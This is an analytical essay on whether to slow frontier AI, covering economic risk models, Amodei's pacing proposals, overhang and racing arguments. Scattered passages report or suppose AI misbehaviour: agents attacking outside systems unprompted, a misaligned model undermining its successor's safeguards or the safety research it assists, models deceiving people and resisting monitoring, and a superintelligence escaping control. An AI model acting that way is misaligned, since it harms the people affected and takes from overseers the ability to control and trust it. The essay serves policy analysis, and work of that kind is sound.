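A simple calculation reproduces most of the effect of longer lives. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, apart from deaths. Adding a death rate of 1% a year brings the total discount to 2%, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its annual value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67, and a 25% risk of extinction brings it back down to 50. So when γ is 2, about 25 of the 29 percentage points come from living longer and about 4 from getting richer. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", whereas extra consumption has diminishing returns.

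The prospect of better medicine is therefore a strong reason to accept the risks of faster AI development, while the prospect of greater wealth is a weak one. The upper half of the table applies for readers who expect clinical trials and biology to hold medicine back however capable AI becomes.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. If the AI brings unlimited growth but no medical progress, and γ is 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, since extinction then destroys more of what people value. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The model's constant birth rate inflates the 91% figure, because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever and the planner counts every extra person as a gain.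 When Jones instead assumes a stable number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

The blogger harsimony (2024) makes the population effect explicit in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, which supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If twice as many people are twice as good, the acceptable risk of extinction is 52%. It drops to 36% if extra people count on a logarithmic scale, and to 8% if their value falls off more steeply. harsimony points out that a society willing to take such risks repeatedly would almost certainly destroy itself. Humanity would have a 17% chance of surviving five gambles that each carried a 30% chance of extinction.

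In Jones's model, the planner can accept or refuse the AI but cannot make it safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while research lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk has stopped falling. The models are therefore a poor guide to whether a pause is worthwhile, but a better guide to how much risk would be acceptable at the end of one.

A later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), questions whether people could have both safety and very fast growth. In the paper's model, humanity survives if it gives up transformative AI, or if it builds the AI and keeps control. In both cases people still make the important decisions, and they decide too slowly for growth to accelerate massively. Very fast growth comes only if AI takes control, which is also when extinction becomes likely. Jones's planner hopes to survive and enjoy 10% growth, but there may be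 few such outcomes in this model.

The same paper shows that discounting, or caring less about later years, can distort the choice so much that decades of rapid growth outweigh an extinction that is certain to follow. The April 2026 revision nevertheless concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that current efforts are insufficient.

### State risk and transition risk

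Jones compares AI with a world that has no risk of human extinction. If people already face an extinction risk that AI could remove, refusing AI is less safe than this comparison suggests. For example, suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills everyone, and that AI would end this danger. With 10% growth and γ at 2, adding these assumptions to Jones's second model raises the acceptable risk from AI from 4.9% to about 9.6%.

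Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger builds up for as long as countries keep their missiles on alert. This gives people a reason to leave the dangerous situation quickly. Switching on the first superintelligence would be a transition risk, which people face once, so they have a reason to prepare first if preparation helps.

Binder's model of when to launch superintelligence gives a rule for weighing the risk of launching against the risk of waiting. Let r be the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, and q the chance that a launch today would go well. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in q is greater than r. For instance, if a year of safety research would raise q from 80% to 80.4%, the proportional increase is 0.5%. Waiting is then worthwhile if r is 0.1%, but not if r is 1%.

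If r never falls below some minimum, humanity will eventually go extinct unless it launches, so under the rule it should launch one day, however dangerous launching still is. The rule also shows why governments might disagree about when to launch. In the earlier example, where r was 0.1% and a launch became roughly 10% less dangerous each year, humanity did best to wait until the danger fell to 1%. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch once the danger fell to 9%.

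### The time of perils

Binder's rule takes the background danger as given, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how technology changes that danger over time. They start from the idea, which they trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan among others, that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is powerful enough to destroy itself but does not yet spend enough on safety to prevent this. Humanity is unlikely to have a long future unless this danger is temporary.

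In the simplest model, the yearly chance of extinction depends only on the level of technology. In an example with invented numbers, there are two dangerous stages, each lasting 20 years at normal speed. The yearly risk is 0.1% in the first stage and 1% in the second, and then people are safe.

| Policy, starting in the first stage | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
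| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal speed | 80% | 80% |
| Twice the normal speed | 90% | 90% |
| Pause for 20 years, then go at normal speed | 79% | 79% |
| Stop for ever | 90% | 37% |

Going twice as fast halves the total exposure, though it would look reckless to people living through it because it brings the more dangerous second stage forward by ten years. The pause is slightly harmful because people spend 20 more years at risk and then go through the second stage anyway. It would be worthwhile only if it lowered the yearly risk in that stage from 1% to less than 0.9%.

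Stopping permanently gives good results over a period of 100 years but bad results over 1,000, so someone who cares only about people now alive might prefer it to continuing at normal speed, while someone who wants humanity to last should not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century, and if this happened often enough, humanity would probably not survive.

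A participant in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stopping might be better if risk is low now but will peak at a very high level. The objection holds if, for example, the yearly risk in the second stage is 10%. The chance of getting through both stages would then be 13% at normal speed and 36% at double speed. A society that stopped in the first stage would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and could use that time to look for a safer way forward.

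### Why richer people might buy more safety

The simple model does not explain why technology should ever become safe. Aschenbrenner originally answered, in a 2020 draft written before he worked at OpenAI, that people will pay for safety once they are rich enough. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". At first the yearly danger grows with the economy, but a faster-growing economy reaches the pivot sooner. Aschenbrenner put the conclusion more boldly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

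Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version works as follows:

1. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A. A planner chooses what share x of this they actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending money or by banning profitable but dangerous products.
2. The yearly chance of extinction is δ̄A^α x^β. Here δ̄ is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly technology raises the danger and how strongly sacrifice lowers it.
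3. While people are poor, they need the consumption more than the safety. The planner sets x at 1, and the danger rises with technology.
4. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. After some date the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the danger falls.

The danger therefore rises and then falls as a society develops, a pattern called a Kuznets curve that economists have also used to describe pollution. Humanity has a positive chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never value extra safety enough compared with extra consumption.

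The same assumption about wealth thus supports opposite policies. In Jones's model, a high γ means growth is not worth much risk, so the planner should run the AI briefly or not at all. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a high γ means growth will lead people to buy safety, so the planner should welcome it. The policies differ because Jones assumes people are safe once they stop, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume they remain at risk.

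Their illustration suggests that the benefit of speed is small. They set γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's yearly risk of extinction at about 0.1%. The yearly risk then rises until about the middle of this century and falls afterward, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap also carried a one-time extinction risk of a little over 1%, it would lower the chance of survival overall. Many people who want to slow AI down think it carries a much bigger risk than that, so they could accept the whole model and still want to slow down.

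### When speed itself is dangerous

In the models discussed so far, the danger comes from having a technology. It might instead come from developing it, for example if each new AI system could be the one that escapes control. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, recalls Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a deadly black one. Drawing faster means that any black ball comes out sooner, but it doesn't change the chance of drawing one.

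Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the yearly danger grow with the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). If developers go twice as fast, they finish in half the time.

- If ζ is 1, the danger doubles each year but lasts half as long, so the total is unchanged.
- If ζ is 2, the danger is four times as high for half as long, so the total doubles.
- If ζ is ½, the danger rises by only 41% and lasts half as long, so the total falls by about 29%.

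Whether slowing down frontier AI makes it safer largely depends on why accidents happen. If each new model has some fixed chance of being uncontrollable, speed doesn't affect the risk. If developers who hurry also skip tests, or release a second model before they understand the first, ζ is above 1 and going slower is safer. Delays in noticing a problem, such as OpenAI's in July, matter more when models improve faster.

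Safety policy can partly offset the danger of speed, because people who see more danger at once are willing to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this makes acceleration safe in more cases. But they warn that their formula exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that protecting against several experiments costs no more than protecting against one. That is true of testing sewage for new viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

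State and transition risks can also occur together. The newest version of the paper, from December 2025, looks for the speed of technological growth that minimises the total risk. According to its abstract, this speed is typically positive and may easily be high. It may be finite, but is above zero whenever there is any state risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

In a simple version with ζ = 2, a dangerous period lasts 20 years at today's speed, with a state risk of 0.1% a year, or 2% in total. At that speed, the total transition risk is either 5% or 1%, and it rises in proportion to speed. The table adds the two risks, which slightly overstates the chance of extinction.

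| Speed compared with today | Total if the transition risk is 5% | Total if the transition risk is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| About two-thirds | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| The same | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 1.4 times | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| Double | 11.0% | 3.0% |

In both columns, stopping permanently would be the worst policy, because the state risk would keep accumulating. The safest speed is about two-thirds of today's if the transition risk is 5%, and about 1.4 times today's if it is 1%. The result that growth should be above zero is therefore an argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that anyone should speed up.

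Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the paper. 2PM, a business newsletter, uses it to argue that slowing down usually raises the total danger, and tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, a newsletter by a writer who favours faster growth, argues that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, because taking the ten steps to safe AI in five years rather than 20 means less exposure to danger. This is right if each year between steps is dangerous, but taking the steps faster does not reduce the danger if it comes from the steps themselves.

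Neither newsletter emphasizes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner model an equal acceleration of all technology. In one of their examples, speeding up only some technology is disastrous. The yearly danger in that example is the level of technology multiplied by society's lack of protection, which shrinks over time regardless of how fast technology grows. Humanity has a chance of surviving if technology grows slowly enough for protection to catch up, but extinction is certain if technology grows too fast for that. Faster AI progress could also speed up the development of vaccines and secure software, but it may not speed up laws, treaties or the training of inspectors.

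According to the commenter on the early draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that more people and computing power help more with building an unsafe AI than a safe one. If so, growth that supplied more of both would widen the gap between capability and safety.

### Who would make the sacrifice

Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for a time of perils, though he rejects it along with the others. According to the *Summary* of his paper, he objected that Aschenbrenner's first model made consumption the source of danger, when technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. A society that consumes less still knows how to make a virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their current model, in which technology drives the danger, is robust to this criticism. They are right that it no longer depends on the assumption he attacked.

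The model still assumes that a society could always lower its risk by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety (the condition that β is greater than α). If that is false, a richer society would be willing to pay for safety but would have nothing effective to buy, and extinction would be certain unless consumption fell to zero. Nobody yet knows whether spending can secure reliable control of a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had already conceded in 2020 that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

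Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, makes a more basic criticism, reported in a comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He objects that the model treats policy as if all of humanity jointly chose the best trade-off between consumption and danger. But a country that gives up income for safety pays the whole cost, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people counted only its own citizens' lives, it would spend as though each life saved were worth a twentieth as much. Getting richer raises what a country is willing to pay but does not remove this problem, since the rich countries that had damaged the ozone layer still needed a treaty to stop.

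Rivalry can also reverse the advice to wait. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, December 2025) models the United States and China as racing to build advanced AI even though each knows that it could cause a global catastrophe. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty would predict that they delay.

The world seems to spend less on reducing existential risk than a planner who chose well would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that it spent about $100 million specifically on this in 2020, or little more than a cent per person. They think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and programmes that also serve other purposes. But they also cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments do far too little even by the standards they apply to other risks.

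Jones addresses spending in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, but his earlier figures already suggest a large amount. He values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. Giving up a tenth of the average American's consumption for a year, or $4,000, would be worthwhile if it lowered their chance of dying by at least 0.04 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations. Whether the money would reduce the risk that much depends on what researchers could do with it.

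Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful about policy than many who quote them. They say that slowing technology lowers the total danger only if governments fail badly and for a long time to provide the safety people want, or if speed is itself a large enough source of danger. They recommend targeted safety measures that slow general progress only a little. They also write that their paper does not support the view, which they think one might read into Andreessen's manifesto, that society should never give up much consumption for safety. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. An accelerationist who relies on the model but opposes such regulation loses one of the model's two reasons for expecting growth to be safe.

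## Whether more time makes AI safer

Bostrom's timing models use an assumed yearly fall in AI risk to calculate how long people should wait. They don't cover what would make the risk fall. A slowdown helps only if it lets people learn or prepare more than they would at full speed. Some people who fear AI doubt that it would and think faster progress could be safer.

### Two arguments from safety

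The safety argument for going slowly is that developers are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to understand and control it, and that a slowdown would give researchers time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that this gap could widen quickly once AI automates AI research.

Slowing down would also give the rest of society time to adapt. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* asks for a slowdown of a few decades, so that people who understand the risks can reach positions of power and a generation can grow up with AI.

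The safety argument for speed is that researchers need capable models. Grace lists several versions among the objections she has heard to slowing down. One is that safety work goes best just before dangerous AI exists, so developers should get close to it quickly and then stop. This resembles Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In other versions, faster progress now would make later progress smoother or slower.

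Practice may matter as much as research for making AI safer. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety rules early and revise them as problems appear. Companies can't learn this way if they stop building and using AI, but they also need enough time between models to notice what went wrong.

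These arguments differ in whether they assume safety is limited by time, effort or the AI systems available to study. Passing a law or training inspectors takes time, no matter how many researchers a company hires. Searching a company's software for security flaws mostly takes effort. Studying how an AI system deceives people requires a system that can deceive them.

Suppose developers are five years from a dangerous system and build a better model every year. The table compares four policies in invented units of safety progress.

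| What safety progress depends on | No delay | Extra year now | Extra year at the end | Twice the researchers, no delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar time: 10 units every year | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Effort: 10 units a year from today's researchers | 50 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Capability: 2 units in the first year, doubling with each new model | 62 | 64 | 94 | 124 |

If progress on safety depends on calendar time, a delay is the only policy compared here that helps. If it depends on effort, hiring more researchers helps more than a year's delay. If it depends on the capability of the models available to study, a year's delay now achieves almost nothing, but a year's delay at the end raises total progress by half. That later delay would help less if researchers quickly ran out of things to learn from each model.

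### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 but supports one now because he thinks the models have become worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

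Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was already moving toward this position in June, when he called the evidence of AI's power and risks undeniable, citing the threat that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview posed to cybersecurity.

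His September plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
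3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's change of mind is consistent if safety depends on capability, as in the last row of the table. But a slowdown in 2023 could also have given governments more time to begin training inspectors and planning how to verify agreements, neither of which had to wait for better models. The employees who signed the July statement say that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI deliberately.

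His argument is also hard to use in advance. It implies that people should slow down after models become capable enough to learn from but before they become too dangerous to study. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, that period may be short. Someone who always expected the next model to be more informative could keep postponing the slowdown until it was too late.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

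The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that people would have the option to slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

On 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the principles in detail. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

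The other two principles directly limit speed. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work, but not to advance its next frontier models. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

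The comparison fits because the wait would have a bigger effect as AI research got faster. Suppose a company needs its newest model's help to build the next one, and makes no progress towards the next one during the wait. The table shows how many days would then pass from one model to the next.

| Days to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
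| 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 19 | 65 | 95 |

A 90-day wait makes a six-month model development cycle 50% longer and a five-day cycle 19 times as long. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a company could complete only about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 cycles a year. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Either wait would slow progress less than the table suggests, because people and older models could continue the work. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, each too minor to count as a much more capable model.

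Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and plans to add more than 100 others, including some who lead its capabilities work. It says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is evidence that a delay can free people for useful work, although the number does not show how serious the problems were or whether the next model will be better aligned. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them.

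Which stage of development a company delays also matters. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a rule that delays only public release could come too late. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company's internal AI builds a misaligned successor that becomes superintelligent within months, long before its descendants kill anyone. Delaying public release would also widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can examine. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it restricts how a company uses a new model internally. But, like Bostrom's late pause, it doesn't protect against a model that is already dangerous during training or testing.

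### Waiting for evidence instead of a date

Amodei's fifth principle is a set of safety checkpoints. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model above one until its safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but has not proposed specific thresholds.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, similarly recommends that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have become more capable.

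The delay would last as long as companies took to meet the requirement. That could be a month, but if no company ever met it, development would stop for good. OpenAI accepts the possibility of a permanent stop in principle, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. It also wants to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

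OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it.

Developers can calculate perplexity without asking the model to perform a dangerous task. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do, because one may have better tools or more training in hacking. Developers would also have to use the same text and method of calculation for the scores to be comparable.

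Thresholds are useful only if companies cannot easily fake the evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's requirements but doubts they would be strict enough. He expects a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without taking the exercise seriously. He also says the embedded evaluators have not received all the access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

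### Whether AI can speed up safety research

If AI systems can do alignment research, a month of delay will produce more progress on alignment as the systems improve. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a promising experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, between five and seven days.

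The difference is large, but the experiment involved only two people and one problem, which had a numerical measure of success. Fist and Khan warn that AI's progress in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier tasks. Much alignment research is messier, because a dangerous system may behave exactly like a safe one until it has a chance to do harm.

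AI also helps to build more capable models. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. According to Fist and Khan, Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities had shown no recent speed-up as of August, so the effect on the whole frontier was less clear. If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, each month would produce twice as much safety work but dangerous AI would arrive in half as many months, so the total safety work done before it arrived would be the same.

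Safety research could fall behind capability research if people had to check more of it by hand. Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks of research and five weeks of human checking. If AI cuts the research to one week, the project takes six weeks instead of 15, so it goes 2.5 times as fast. A capability project with ten weeks of research and an automatic test at the end would go about ten times as fast.

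Amodei's waiting period would help here, because safety researchers could use the newest model while capability researchers had to use older ones. If the new model doubled the speed of safety research, researchers could do as much in a 90-day wait as in 180 days with the old one. The waiting period requires companies to give safety researchers enough computing power and regulators to tell the two kinds of research apart, which can be difficult. For example, training AI on people's ratings of its answers began partly as alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially successful.

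Relying on a model whose own alignment is uncertain creates a further danger. Fist and Khan note that a misaligned model in charge of building its successor could undermine the safeguards planned for the new system. It might also undermine research it was supposed to help with. People could reduce this danger by checking the work themselves or by using several unrelated models to check it, but this would take some of the time that automation had saved.

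### Overhang

Bostrom warned that a temporary ban could leave an overhang of unused computing power or methods. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and governments ban larger runs for two years but let factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, a company can train a model with four times as much computing power as the last one. Without the ban, it would have trained a model with twice as much after the first year, and researchers could have studied that model before the next one arrived.

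In this example, the ban means people lose the chance to learn from the model in between, but it does not make the most powerful model arrive sooner. The ban could still be worthwhile if people used the two years to prepare in ways that did not require a better model.

A related argument is that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant guessed that making today's AI look as good as it otherwise would in a year would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. They reasoned that investment, chip supply and the number of trained researchers take time to grow, and that better AI speeds up this growth by less than a year. On this estimate, a one-year speed-up now would mean a year less with weaker models but half a year more with stronger ones.

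On this estimate, the speed-up makes AI safer overall if a later year is worth more than twice as much to safety as a year now. In the capability row of the first table, an extra year is worth 2 units now and 32 at the end. If the speed-up took away a year now and added half a year at the end, it would lose 2 units and gain 16. A one-year slowdown now would gain 2 units and lose 16.

However, the researcher who made this estimate thought faster progress had probably been helpful until around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and harmful since. But he admitted he might later decide that safety work in 2023 had achieved too little for the lost time to matter much, which is close to what Amodei now believes.

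The half-year estimate is a guess, and another participant had some evidence against it. A preliminary study of AI and other technologies found no sign that a large advance made later progress slower, though it had limited data and no rigorous statistical analysis. If the finding is right, speeding up AI by a year shortens the time available by a full year, because no later slowdown makes up for it.

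The overhang argument also fails in several other cases:

- **The restraint covers the inputs.** If governments limit the production of chips as well as their use, companies have less unused computing power when the limit ends.
- **The restraint ends gradually.** A cap on training runs that rises slowly prevents a sudden jump, provided that governments keep enforcing it.
- **Success attracts more investment.** Impressive models may persuade investors to pay for more chips and researchers, so a speed-up now would also speed up later progress.
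- **AI does most of the research.** The half-year estimate depends on slow processes such as training new researchers. If AI replaces them, reaching today's level of AI a year earlier could bring every later level forward by nearly a year too.

The argument is therefore stronger against a long training ban that lets chip production continue than against Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In that time, a company could accumulate at most a few months of unused methods and computing power, and it could use them only when the next cycle starts.

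### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some people support pacing because they want rapid progress to continue. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this view with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". It adapts a military saying which means that soldiers who move carefully often finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

An accident that led governments to stop development might be the most damaging mistake in AI short of a catastrophe. Fist and Khan warn that public pressure after serious harm could produce badly designed or draconian laws, and cite the proposed ban on data centres as an example of what politicians might do. Suppose that pacing delays AI by two months a year for five years, or ten months in total, and that a serious accident would lead to a three-year halt. Pacing then makes AI arrive sooner on average only if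 it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 28 percentage points. Someone who cares only about speed would therefore have reason to favour pacing only if they thought a halt was quite likely without it.

The case for slowing down frontier AI is stronger if progress can continue elsewhere. Fist and Khan propose that, if pacing becomes necessary, governments should restrict only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Companies could then move staff and computing power to safety work and to applying AI in other fields, such as biology. Fist and Khan want the US government to prepare for pacing, partly by extending America's lead over other countries so that it has more time to act, but they do not call for a slowdown now. A reader objected that trying to extend the lead could encourage the same race at the frontier that pacing would restrain.

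Mowshowitz thinks the two sides agree more than they realise about how fast AI should advance. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he writes that opponents of the employees' statement want progress that is very fast by historical standards, and that most of its signatories want progress at least that fast. The signatories are trying to avoid something far faster, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about whether such an acceleration will happen, because a speed limit would do little harm if AI would never have reached it.

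Business leaders have also opposed pacing, including Ravi Kumar S (2026), chief executive of the technology company Cognizant, whose article *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* was published in TIME on 28 September. Opponents of pacing can accept that safety work takes time and still doubt that companies would use a delay for it. A company that lost revenue might cut its safety team or spend the delay preparing a larger training run. Banks and hospitals might also wait longer for models that could help them repair their software.

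These are reasons to attach conditions to the extra time. Amodei's waiting period, for instance, would allow safety work with the new model but not require it, so how much was done would still depend on how many researchers and how much computing power companies assigned to it.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that a delay of a year or two would not be nearly enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

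1. Developers do not design an AI system's goals directly. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody understands the result well enough to know what it will pursue.
2. A system that behaves well in training may pursue something else when it has more power. Evolution, for example, shaped people to reproduce, but people invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably use resources that humans need to survive, and humans could not stop it.
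4. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system capable of killing everyone.

The last step conflicts with Amodei's reason for slowing down now. He thinks researchers can learn how to align powerful AI by studying current models. Yudkowsky and Soares think that lessons from a system that cannot take over may not hold for one that can, much as a space probe can pass its tests on the ground and still fail after launch, when engineers cannot repair it.

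They want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. Governments would put advanced chips under international monitoring, and nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient methods. These measures respond to the overhang argument because they limit both the computing power and the methods that could produce a sudden jump.

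In 2023, Yudkowsky declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a short pause because he thought a short pause was too little. In an essay for TIME, he noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate why this view leads to a different policy. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 25% and that each year of research halves it. A two-year delay cuts the risk to about 6%. Now suppose that the risk is 90% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. After two years it is still 81%, and even after 30 years it is 19%. Someone who believes the first set of numbers should be very interested in pacing, but the second set would justify wanting a decades-long ban.

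Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and monitor their systems, so he objects to treating it as fixed. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have found deception and other failures in models that were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so they can discover at least some problems in advance. But this doesn't show that they could fix those problems in a much more capable system, and OpenAI reports that models are getting harder to monitor.

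Mowshowitz complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's main practical objection to pausing, that authoritarian states might build AI first, would not apply in that case.

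A short delay could still help people who want a long one if governments used it to negotiate a treaty. A commenter under *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* says that many people who see no promise in current alignment research value a little extra time mainly because it could lead to a lot more. In the most pessimistic version of this view, success depends on future researchers with enhanced intelligence, who might be decades away. Pacing could make a longer delay less likely if voters took a 14-day wait as a sign that the companies had the danger under control.

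## Arguments from racing against rivals

Amodei opposes a pause, and Trump opposes any slowdown, partly because a rival might build powerful AI first. Someone who makes this argument can accept that AI is dangerous and that extra time would make it safer, but still want to hurry because they expect a rival to use that time to win.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

1. If we slow down, a rival will keep going.
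2. Whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than ours.
4. Going faster makes us more likely to win.

The first premise needs evidence about what the rival wants to build and whether it could build it alone. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about artificial general intelligence. But he thinks Chinese officials and most of the industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into machines. This is partly because China is short of chips and capital, so its aims could change if it got more of them.

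Supporting the second premise requires showing that the winner's lead would be large and would last. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military advantage would require AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere, and to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that AI has no finish line, and that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. However, four years could be long enough if the leader's AI were improving itself throughout.

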